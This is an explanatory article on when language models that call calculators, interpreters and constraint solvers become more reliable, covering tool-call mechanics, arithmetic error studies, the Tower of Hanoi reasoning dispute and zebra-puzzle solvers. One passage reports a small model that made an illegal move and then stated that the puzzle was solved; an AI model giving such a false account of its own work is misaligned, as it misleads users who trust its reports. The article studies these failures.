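# AI agents that call solvers and code checkers, and when this makes them more reliable

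## How a language model hands a calculation to a program

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. A vision-language model does the same from images as well as text. Both can attempt arithmetic, logic puzzles or structural calculations, but they do so by predicting the next token, whereas an ordinary program follows an exact procedure. For some years, developers have connected models to programs, so that a model can pass part of a task to a calculator, a Python interpreter, a constraint solver, an engineering simulator or a test suite, and use the result.

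Most of these programs are deterministic tools, meaning they always return the same output for the same input. The output can still be wrong, since a program with a bug gives the same wrong answer every time. The model turns the user's question into input for the program (the translation step) and turns the program's output into the answer the user reads (the reporting step). Whether this combination does better than the unaided model, meaning the same model answering without tools, depends largely on how often those two steps fail and how good the unaided model already was.

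### One calculation, step by step

Suppose a printing company has shipped 6,093 boxes of 48,217 labels each, and customers have returned 1,250 labels. If a user asks how many labels the customers still have, the answer is 293,784,931.

The developer supplies a list of tools before the user asks a question. Each entry contains the tool's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema that formally specifies its arguments. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the service inserts these entries into the system message, which holds the standing instructions that precede the user's words. The model therefore receives this text in its context, but never the tool's code.

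The model then generates a structured request, known as a tool call, instead of an answer. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes for the Claude models, the request contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input, here `48217 * 6093 - 1250`. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model runs nothing itself. The host program, which is either the developer's application or the provider's own server, runs the calculator, adds the result to the conversation under the same identifier and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then makes another call or writes a sentence for the user.

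The calculator cannot detect mistakes the model makes when writing the expression or copying the result. If the model writes `+ 1250` instead of `- 1250`, the calculator returns 293,787,431 and no error message, which makes this a silent error. If the calculator returns the right number but the model drops a digit while copying it, the user gets a wrong answer. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the arguments fit the schema. This helps against missing fields or text in place of a number, but not against a plus sign where a minus belongs, because that expression also fits the schema.

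### What happens without the tool

An unaided model predicts the answer token by token from the left, although carries in long addition and multiplication move from right to left. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for plain addition. They drew 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for only the sum. All of the models lost accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

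Most of the errors were of two kinds. The model either shifted one number by a few places before adding, or carried wrongly, by carrying a one when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. These two mistakes explain 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, apparently because its tokens hold three digits each, though the accuracy of a sensible addition procedure would not depend on this. The carrying mistakes were roughly independent of each other. If the model makes a mistake with probability p at each column that adds up to 9 or 10, a sum with n such columns is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum typically has about 15 of them, so an error rate of 2% per column (an invented figure) would leave 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, of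 the sums correct.

Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on 16,991 problems. When small Qwen models got a digit wrong near the right-hand end, they usually replaced an odd digit with another odd one, or an even digit with another even one. Wrong digits further left tended to be off by one. Both kinds of error are hard to spot by eye.

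When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro execute code, it usually wrote a short Python script and did much better. The remaining errors came from calculations where the model had not used the tool or had miscopied its result.

Models get more calculations right mainly because the program is run, not because they write it. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the effect of running code from that of writing it, which might help by making the model more orderly. They gave six mostly small models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of algorithmic task, including arithmetic, sorting and graph problems. The models got 17.2% right when they reasoned in prose, 17.4% when they wrote a Python program and worked through it in text, and 48.8% when a Python interpreter ran the same programs. Even with the interpreter, more than half the answers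 were wrong, because the programs were wrong or did not run. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports similar evidence that execution matters. Two models that kept a successful program in their context, but could no longer run code, scored 0.4% or less.

### Solvers and checkers, pipelines and agents

A calculator evaluates an expression. A solver takes a formally stated problem and finds an answer that satisfies it, or shows that none exists. A checker accepts or rejects an answer that something else produced, as a test suite does with code.

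Szeider (2025), in *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol*, describes a program that lets a language model build a formal problem line by line. After each line, a validator checks the text and returns an error message for any malformed declaration, such as `vr 1xy`, so that the model can rewrite it. The solver searches for a solution only when the problem statement is complete.

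A user can conclude different things from a solver's answer and a checker's pass. A solver's answer is right if the translation was right and the solver is sound, meaning that whatever it declares true follows from its input. With a checker, the answer still comes from the model, and a pass means only that the answer met the conditions the checker tests. For example, a function that crashes on an empty list can pass a test suite that doesn't include one. If a solver produces a timetable, the user can compare it with the original request, but if the solver reports that no timetable exists, the user can only inspect the formal statement, perhaps for a constraint that nobody asked for. Szeider has a second model instance do this inspection.

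It also matters whether the model decides when the tool runs. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code determines the sequence of steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own tool use. The interpreter condition in the experiment by Tong and colleagues is a short workflow: the model writes a program, the interpreter always runs it, and its output is the answer, with no reporting step. An agent chooses whether to call a tool and which one (which is hard when there are hundreds), reads the result and may call again. It can repair a program that crashed, but it can also skip a tool it needed, as Gemini sometimes did with its sums. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for tasks where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns that agents cost more and can compound their errors. OpenAI allows intermediate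 arrangements, in which developers force or forbid a call.

Most early systems were pipelines. In PAL (program-aided language models) and Program of Thoughts, both from 2022, a model wrote its reasoning as Python and an interpreter did the computation. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods alongside later systems that call logic solvers. ReAct, also from 2022, is a loop in which a model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), Toolformer showed in 2023 that a model could learn, largely without human labels, when and how to call a calculator or a search engine. Providers have since built code execution into their services. Anthropic runs Claude's code on its own servers, and Claude may run code several times before the user sees a reply.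 OpenAI, whose current examples use GPT-6 Astra, also supports a mode, described in *Programmatic tool calling*, in which the model writes a JavaScript program that calls other tools, including a code interpreter. By default, current frontier models decide when to make a call.

### What counts as reliable

Reliability includes both accuracy, the share of right answers, and consistency over repeated runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and averaging the results over tasks. A task that succeeds ten times out of ten scores 1, and so does one that fails ten times out of ten, because the user knows what to expect. Eight successes out of ten score 0.36, and five score 0. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks therefore scores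 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0, although both are 50% accurate. Rabanser and colleagues also count robustness, predictability and safety as parts of reliability. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

The remaining part is whether the answer is justified, meaning that it follows from the question as the user put it. A program can multiply the wrong quantities and still happen to get the right total. A solver can correctly report "no solution", but only because the model made up a constraint. Both answers are correct but unjustified, and a grader that compares only final answers will count them as successes.

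Only the middle step, running the program, is deterministic. A model samples its tokens with some randomness, so it may write a different program each time it gets the same question, and the interpreter will execute a bad program as exactly as a good one. Developers can often reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had to test GPT-5.5 at temperature 1 because the lower setting was unavailable. Szeider ran twenty problems five times each and found all hundred results correct on manual inspection, but the runs were not identical. On one puzzle the model called the solver an average of 7.4 times over five runs, so the number of calls must have varied. Because execution is deterministic, anyone who has the program and its input can reproduce the output, which they can't do with a page of predicted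 reasoning.

### The break-even rule

For accuracy, a simple product shows when delegation pays. Let t be the chance that the model translates the question correctly, s the chance that the tool then returns a correct result, and r the chance that the model then reports that result correctly. Let d be the accuracy of the unaided model on the same questions. Leaving lucky hits aside, delegation wins when

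t × s × r > d.

Each factor counts only those cases in which the earlier steps went right, so the multiplication does not require the errors to be independent.

Suppose t = 0.85, s = 1 and r = 0.98, so the product is 0.833. This is better than an unaided model with d = 0.70 but worse than one with d = 0.95. A better solver would not help, because with s = 1 the solver already makes no errors. To beat the stronger model with r unchanged, t would have to exceed 0.95 / 0.98, or roughly 0.97.

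Lucky hits are correct answers reached despite a faulty step, for instance because the model disregards a bad result. The data from Tong and colleagues give a rough idea of how common they are. A model working through the program in text still reached the right answer in about 3% of the cases where the program failed or gave a wrong result, and it went wrong in about two thirds of the cases where the program was right. Lucky hits should be more frequent on easier questions, which the model could answer anyway, so the rule will somewhat understate the value of delegation there.

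The unaided accuracy d depends heavily on how many exact steps a task takes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on tasks that require tracking a changing state without error, and estimates that unaided accuracy falls below 50% between 19 and 31 steps. On its permutation puzzles, the models reached 76–94% with tools and 17–42% without. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) found that four reasoning models predicted the results of short programs with 85–98% accuracy unaided. When unaided accuracy is that high, a translation step with t = 0.85 would lower accuracy. However, a tool corrected 58% of the errors that came from faulty computation, which is a reason to call it selectively.

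Wu and colleagues make the same point about individual questions. When the model would already be right without a tool, calling one cannot improve the answer and may spoil it. Their most drastic example uses GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with large numbers. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, got 2% right when it called a calculator on 97% of the problems, and 14% right when calls were capped at 20% of them. The calculator was always exact, but the model often failed to make use of it. Strong models could also gain from choosing better when to call a tool. Web search is not deterministic, but it involves the same choice. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on one task without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. Choosing the better option for each question in hindsight would have given 0.94.

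## Running the Tower of Hanoi instead of writing out its moves

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move to the third peg, the other n − 1 disks have to move to the middle peg, and afterwards they have to move on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

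A short Python program can follow the same reasoning:

```python
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print(n, source, target)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)

hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)
```

Each printed line gives a disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. For a larger puzzle, only the number 15 changes.

The individual moves are easy as well. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes a rule that identifies the disk for any move by the position of the last 1 in the move's number, written in binary. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the player moves the third-smallest disk. The puzzle is hard for a language model because it takes many moves, and the number of moves roughly doubles with every extra disk.

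### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, used the puzzle to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models with and without such reasoning, and also tested o3-mini. None of the models had tools. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model and puzzle size, allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. A solution did not have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made it wrong.

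Claude with reasoning solved five disks almost every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 still got 18.2% right at eight disks and collapsed at nine. At temperature zero it collapsed at eight, so random sampling was not the main cause. Near the collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues also put pseudocode for the recursive algorithm into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and the collapse came at roughly the same point.

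In a comment published the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. Lawsen reports very high accuracy, with answers of under 5,000 tokens. The full list would have taken about 328,000 tokens, at Lawsen's estimate of 10 per move.

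This test was very preliminary. Lawsen gives no number of trials and no exact success rate, and concedes in a footnote that the budget was too small for a proper sample. Lawsen had the idea and ran the experiments, but the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen would have named it as first author if the preprint server's rules had allowed this. A later version of the comment corrects a mistake in the token calculation. Still, the result is easy to believe, because the recursive function is a textbook example that the models have probably seen many times in training.

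The comment's other claim, that the original failures came from limits on output length, is weaker. Lawsen's own estimate is that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the 255 moves for eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen therefore argues that models cut their answers short before they reach the limit, and cites a replication in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Guo and colleagues analysed failed attempts at their permutation puzzles, 21% had ended too early, but in 35% the model had mixed up the current state and in 27% it had applied an operation wrongly. Stopping early also doesn't explain the illegal moves in the Apple experiments, where the first wrong move for eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

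Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. In ten trials per size, the model still failed consistently at about eight disks and above. Two copies of the model working in dialogue struggled from four disks, mostly because they moved disks back and forth without progress. The replication does support Lawsen on a different puzzle, River Crossing, where some of Apple's test cases had no solution. Given solvable cases, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs of passengers.

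A wrong list of moves can also look like a complete solution. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, continued for another 40 steps and then generated a statement that all the disks had reached the target peg. The shortest solution takes 127 moves, so the puzzle could not have been solved by step 63.

Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to measure reasoning, and in their view a model can run a well-known program without understanding the puzzle. That is a fair reason for their experiment. But by the break-even rule, someone who needs the moves is clearly better off having the model write and run a program, because at 15 disks the models' unaided accuracy d is practically zero and the chance t of writing the right function appears to be high.

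### Long procedures without tools in 2026

Newer work shows that models can get much further unaided if developers split the procedure into separate requests. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete 20-disk solution, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call received minimal context and proposed a single move, and the system repeated the call until one candidate led the vote by a fixed margin.

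A simple calculation shows why voting can work over such a distance. Suppose a single call gets a move wrong with probability e, all the wrong calls agree with each other, and the calls are independent. If the vote ends when one candidate leads by k, the wrong candidate wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)ᵏ).

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) measured error rates of at most 0.08 per move for o4-mini on puzzles of up to 12 disks, with the strategy in the prompt and no tools. At a per-move error rate of e = 0.08, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error to about 1 in 1,500, and a lead of six reduces it to about 1 in 2.3 million. If e is above 0.5, (1 − e)/e is below 1, so requiring a larger lead makes the wrong candidate more likely to win.

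Pushkin and Abbé found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n checkers swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Most moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped a checker when copying a long row of identical ones. With voting, it solved 76% of the puzzles at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions from neighbouring positions. This raised the success rate at n = 13 to 76%. With the same method, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the puzzles at n = 17, where a solution has 323 moves. However, each solution used an estimated 43.5 million tokens, while an ordinary program can solve the puzzle in a fraction of a second.

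Guo and colleagues tried three remedies on their permutation puzzles. Asking models to reason for longer raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and telling them the exact number of steps raised it by 3.6 to 6.9 points. Training a small Llama model on 5,000 worked solutions of the right length added 0.9 points. They conclude that the architecture causes the limit, although they trained only one small model. Their 50% threshold of 19 to 31 steps also doesn't apply to every task, since the models in the Apple study solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves. GPT-5.2, the newest model in these experiments, was released at the end of 2025, so current models may well manage more steps.

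### What a tool adds in theory

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove in general that a model with a code interpreter can do things that the same model cannot do in text. They define a trajectory as everything a model writes in response to a prompt, plus any tool output. A model's support is the set of trajectories it has a nonzero probability of producing. Earlier theoretical work found that reinforcement learning on text alone cannot add trajectories to a model's support and can only make existing ones more or less likely.

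A language model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, so plain support is not very informative. Lin and Xu therefore also use the empirical support, which contains only the trajectories with probability of at least a threshold ε.

Their first proof relies on a random oracle. This is an idealised black box that answers every new query with a random string of m bits, and gives the same string again if the query is repeated. Practical hash functions such as SHA-256 behave in a similar way. Suppose that a correct solution y\* has to contain the oracle's answer to some query. A model with access to the oracle gets the string with one call. A model without access has to guess it, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the two models are otherwise identical, then

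q(y\*) = p(y\*) × 2⁻ᵐ,

where p is the probability with the tool and q the probability without it. For example, if p(y\*) is 0.5 and m is 20, q(y\*) is about 0.0000005. Any threshold between the two values puts the solution inside the empirical support of the tool-using model and outside that of the text-only model.

Lin and Xu also state that the tool-using model keeps everything in the text-only model's empirical support, because it can always choose not to call the tool. This shows that every text-only trajectory keeps a probability above zero, but not that the probability stays above the threshold ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a text solution has a probability of 0.012. If the tool-using model calls the interpreter half of the time, that probability may fall to 0.006, below the threshold.

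The second theorem, on token budgets, is more relevant here because the moves of the Tower of Hanoi are not random and a model can in principle work them out in text. Lin and Xu treat all trajectories that carry out the same algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if at least one of its trajectories has a probability above zero and uses at most B tokens. A program's length stays nearly constant as the problem grows, while a written simulation grows in proportion to N for a loop over N numbers and in proportion to 2ⁿ for n disks. Once the problem is large enough, only the program fits into the budget.

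However, the theorem as printed has its quantifiers in the wrong order. It states that there is a single problem size n_B at which the tool-using model has strictly more feasible strategies for every budget B (∃n ∀B). The proof does not support this, because for any fixed size, a large enough budget also has room for the written simulation. A million tokens, for instance, is enough for 15 disks. The proof shows instead that for every budget with room for the program itself, there is a size at which the simulation no longer fits (∀B ∃n).

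Lin and Xu's token count includes the tool's output as well as its input. If the interpreter returns all 32,767 moves to the model, the tool route uses about 328,000 tokens too, and the model may miscopy some of the moves in its answer. Delegation saves tokens here only if the program writes the moves to a file, or passes them directly to the user or a simulator, and returns something short to the model, such as the number of moves.

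### Possible answers and likely answers

Both theorems concern what a model can produce, however rarely. A model that wrote the right program once in a million attempts would satisfy the second theorem. In terms of the break-even rule, the theorems show only that t × s × r is above zero, not that it is above d.

A small change to the puzzle can lower t. The function above assumes that all the disks start on one peg. If a user describes a game already under way and the model still writes the familiar function, the program will print illegal moves without an error message. A simulator that checks each move against the actual starting position would catch the mistake.

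When Guo and colleagues gave models an exact solver for the permutation puzzles, the remaining failures came from mistakes in formatting, parsing or copying. Smaller models failed more often. GPT-4o's accuracy with the solver fell from 94% on the shortest puzzles to 82% on the longest, presumably because longer solutions give the model more to copy.

Lin and Xu's own experiments show how far apart the possible and the likely can be. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With a large k, this comes close to asking whether the model can solve the problem at all, while pass@1 is what a user gets from a single answer. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B to use a Python interpreter and compared it with a text-only version on competition problems:

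| Test | k | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The model with Python solved more problems than the text-only model at every number of attempts. Of the 512 especially hard problems in Omni-MATH-512, it solved 15.4% that the text-only model never solved in 256 attempts, and failed on 1.8% that the text-only model solved. But its single answers were right only about half the time, 31 percentage points below its result with 256 attempts.

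The comparison also favours the tool somewhat. The model with Python had gone through additional reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, while the text-only model in these figures was the original Qwen3-8B, so some of the gap may come from the training. Lin and Xu point out that reinforcement learning on text alone often raises pass@1 but leaves a model behind the original at large k. The model with Python did not fall behind, so the interpreter probably accounts for part of the gain, though the comparison does not show how much.

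### Tools that carry out one step at a time

A tool can take over only part of the procedure. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moves one disk, blocks illegal moves and returns the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, but they still had to choose every move, at least 255 for eight disks. With the tool, their success rates collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. The models typically got stuck in loops, repeating the same moves when they returned to a position, even though they could see their earlier moves. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact number of disks at which success collapsed is uncertain.

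Tools of this kind helped a great deal with mazes. In *GraphWalk*, Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026) generated ten mazes of 10 × 10 cells, half of them walls, with a path of at least 15 steps from start to goal. Without tools, the models received the whole maze as text. With tools, they could look up which neighbouring cells were open and retrieve the connected path through the cells they had visited. The models still did the search themselves, including any backtracking.

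| Model | Mazes solved with tools | Mazes solved without tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o3-mini | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| o4-mini | not tested | 10 of 10 |

GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, made about 16 tool calls per maze and still solved none. The two reasoning models needed no tools and were faster. o4-mini took 43 seconds on average, compared with 127 seconds for GPT-4.1 with tools.

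The tools worked better here than in the Hanoi experiment, probably in part because the task was shorter. GPT-4.1 needed about 21 calls per maze, far fewer than the 255 moves for eight disks. The maze data also included each cell's straight-line distance to the goal, which Ghandi and colleagues consider important for the result. The models in the Hanoi experiment had no comparable hint, so some of the improvement in the mazes may come from this extra information rather than from the tool calls.

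Whether a reasoning model needs tools also depends on the size of the problem. Ghandi and colleagues asked 120 questions about random networks, such as which nodes can be reached from a given node within a certain number of steps. At 100 nodes, o4-mini without tools answered 49.2% correctly and GPT-4.1 with tools answered 29.2%. At 200 nodes, GPT-4.1 led by 28.3% to 24.2%. At 500 nodes, GPT-4.1 still answered 26.7% correctly, while o4-mini fell to 4.2%, although the whole network still fit into its context.

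## Leaving the search in logic grid puzzles to a constraint solver

A logic grid puzzle describes a row of houses whose residents differ in features such as name, lunch and favourite colour, and gives clues such as "Peter is directly left of the spaghetti eater". The player works out which features belong to which house. Many people call these zebra puzzles, after a famous example that asks who owns the zebra. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, which has a recipe that produces every move, a hard zebra puzzle usually requires the player to guess, follow the consequences and take the guess back if they contradict a clue. Constraint solvers automate this kind of search.

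### From clues to constraints

A zebra puzzle is a constraint satisfaction problem. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), He and Wang take their definition of such problems from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Each problem has a set of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and a set of constraints, each specifying which combinations of values some of the variables may take. A solution gives every variable a value and satisfies all the constraints.

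He and Wang's prompts contain a puzzle with three houses, numbered from left to right. The residents are Arnold, Eric and Peter, the lunches are grilled cheese, pizza and spaghetti, and the colours are red, white and yellow. These nine features are the variables, and the domain of each is the house numbers 1, 2 and 3. One constraint per category requires its three features to be in different houses. The clues supply the rest:

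| Clue | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 1. The people who love red and yellow are neighbours | \|red − yellow\| = 1 |
| 2. The spaghetti eater loves yellow | spaghetti = yellow |
| 3. The pizza eater and the person who loves red are neighbours | \|pizza − red\| = 1 |
| 4. Peter is directly left of the spaghetti eater | Peter = spaghetti − 1 |
| 5. The spaghetti eater is Eric | spaghetti = Eric |

A solver can start with any variable. If it starts with spaghetti, the search goes like this:

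1. It tries spaghetti = 1. Clue 4 would put Peter in house 0, which doesn't exist, so the solver takes the value back.
2. It tries spaghetti = 2. Eric and yellow must then be in house 2 as well, and Peter in house 1, which leaves house 3 for Arnold. Red has to be next to yellow, so it can be in house 1 or 3.
3. It tries red = 1. Pizza has to be next to red, which means house 2, but spaghetti is already there.
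4. It tries red = 3. Pizza would again have to be in house 2. Red has no values left, so the solver goes back to spaghetti.
5. It tries spaghetti = 3. This puts Eric and yellow in house 3, Peter in house 2 and Arnold in house 1. Red has to be in house 2 and pizza in house 1, and the remaining features fit too.

Going back to an earlier choice after a conflict is called backtracking. Here it takes only a few steps, because there are 3! = 6 ways to arrange each category and 6³ = 216 ways to fill the grid. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as (H!)ᶠ for H houses and F features per house. The formula printed by He and Wang, H! × F, would give only 18 for this puzzle. Six houses with six features allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ arrangements.

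A language model can write the constraints without solving the puzzle, but the solver will use them even if they are wrong. If the model leaves out clue 3, six arrangements fit the remaining clues. He and Wang's example program asks the solver for only one solution, so it would print one of the six without an error message. If the model reverses clue 4 and puts Peter directly right of the spaghetti eater, exactly one arrangement fits, and it is the mirror image of the correct one. A program that counts solutions would detect the missing clue but not the reversed one.

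### GPT-4o with and without a solver

He and Wang compared written reasoning against solvers on five datasets. GSM8K consists of school word problems. GSM-Reversed has problems of the same kind, but with the answer given and one of the original numbers to be found, and GSM-Hard has problems with much larger numbers. EntailmentBank contains questions about a list of everyday scientific facts. ZebraLogic contains 1,000 zebra puzzles, ranging from two houses with two features to six houses with six features.

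For the solver runs, GPT-4o and the much smaller CodeLlama-13B translated each problem into Prolog, a logic programming language, or into Python with a library for equations or constraints. If the program had a syntax error, the model received the error message and could try again, up to ten times. Some prompts also contained a worked example of a good translation. GPT-4o's results with Python were:

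| Test | Written reasoning | Python, no example | Python with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ZebraLogic, easy | 77.9% | 69.7% | 96.4% |
| ZebraLogic, hard | 8.9% | 26.5% | 62.1% |
| ZebraLogic, all | 28.2% | 38.1% | 71.7% |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 94.6% with written reasoning to 87.7% with Python and no example. On EntailmentBank, it fell from 81.8% to 27.4% with Prolog. He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem needs a lot of search but little implicit reasoning.

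GPT-4o's written solutions to zebra puzzles show why it finds search difficult. It mostly tried to deduce one fact after another instead of testing possibilities. In one puzzle, it correctly placed the science fiction reader in house 3 but then ruled out Peter for that house, although he could have been the science fiction reader. Unaided, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the puzzles with four houses and four features and none of the puzzles with five houses and five features. With Python and the worked example, it solved 75% of the smaller puzzles and 42.5% of the larger ones.

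CodeLlama-13B also improved. With Python and the example, it solved 20.0% of the hard puzzles, more than twice as many as GPT-4o solved by written reasoning.

Puzzle size still mattered with a solver, however. GPT-4o with Python solved only 12.5% of puzzles with six houses and six features, probably because a larger puzzle has more clues to translate and one mistake is enough to spoil the result. The Prolog programs scored zero on 8 of the 25 puzzle sizes because they ran out of stack memory before they found a solution.

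### What the worked example changed

The example in the prompt copies each sentence of the problem into the program as a comment and puts the matching constraint or equation below it. He and Wang call this style declarative, because the program states what must be true and leaves the method to the solver. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write imperative code, which lists the steps of a calculation, so it had to do part of the reasoning itself before the solver ran.

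In one of their problems, Carmen has X dollars, Samantha has 25 more than Carmen, Daisy has 50 more than Samantha, and together they have 400. Without the example, GPT-4o wrote Prolog code that calculates X as (400 − (25 + 50)) / 3, or about 108. This leaves out 25 dollars, because Daisy has Samantha's extra 25 as well as her own extra 50. With the example, GPT-4o wrote a separate equation for each sentence, and the solver can use these to derive the correct answer of 100.

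The example nearly doubled accuracy on ZebraLogic with Python and slightly more than doubled it with Prolog, from 28.9% to 58.8%. Retries made far less difference on these puzzles. On 160 medium-sized ones, GPT-4o with Python and no example went from 49% with one attempt to 51% with ten, while a single attempt with the example reached 84%. Retries did help with Prolog on GSM-Hard, where accuracy without an example rose from 49% to 71%, because many of the first programs did not run. Retries can fix errors that stop a program from running, such as a missing bracket, but they don't fix a wrong constraint in a program that still runs.

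### Knowledge that the text leaves out

Zebra puzzles suit a solver because, unlike EntailmentBank questions, they state everything needed to solve them. One EntailmentBank question asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years, and the 25 facts provided include that light-years are a unit of distance and that stars are light-years apart. When reasoning in prose, GPT-4o combined these two facts and answered "the distance between stars".

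In Prolog, GPT-4o turned the fact about stars into `located_apart(stars, light_years)`, but added no rule that two things located apart have a measurable distance between them. To answer the question, it wrote a rule for measures of how far an object moves, which matches "distance moved" and "distance travelled" but not the distance between stars. A human reader, or a model reasoning in prose, fills this gap without noticing, but a solver can use only what the program contains.

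The word problems in GSM8K also rely on some unstated knowledge, and their arithmetic is easy. GPT-4o already got 94.6% of them right, so by the break-even rule there was little to gain from a solver. The result for EntailmentBank is probably somewhat too pessimistic, since He and Wang report it only for prompts without a worked example. A better prompt might narrow the gap, but it would need to gain more than 54 percentage points to close it.

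### Newer models on the same kind of puzzle

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models solve most of ZebraLogic without a solver. In June 2026, the best unaided result on the official leaderboard was 91.7%, by a January 2025 version of o3-mini, compared with the 71.7% that GPT-4o reached with Python. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists higher results for other 2025 models, including 97.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking.

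A solver can still help a smaller model keep up with larger ones. Skaisgiris and colleagues had models make one tool call per clue, choosing from a fixed set of clue types, and passed the result to a solver. If the solver found no solution or more than one, the model used this feedback to revise its calls. Devstral Small 2, with about a tenth as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-235B, solved 97.9% of the ZebraLogic puzzles this way.

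They also created 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten features. The small open model gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of them with the solver and none without it. But every unaided attempt hit the limit of about 30,000 tokens before reaching an answer, so the difference is partly due to the limit.

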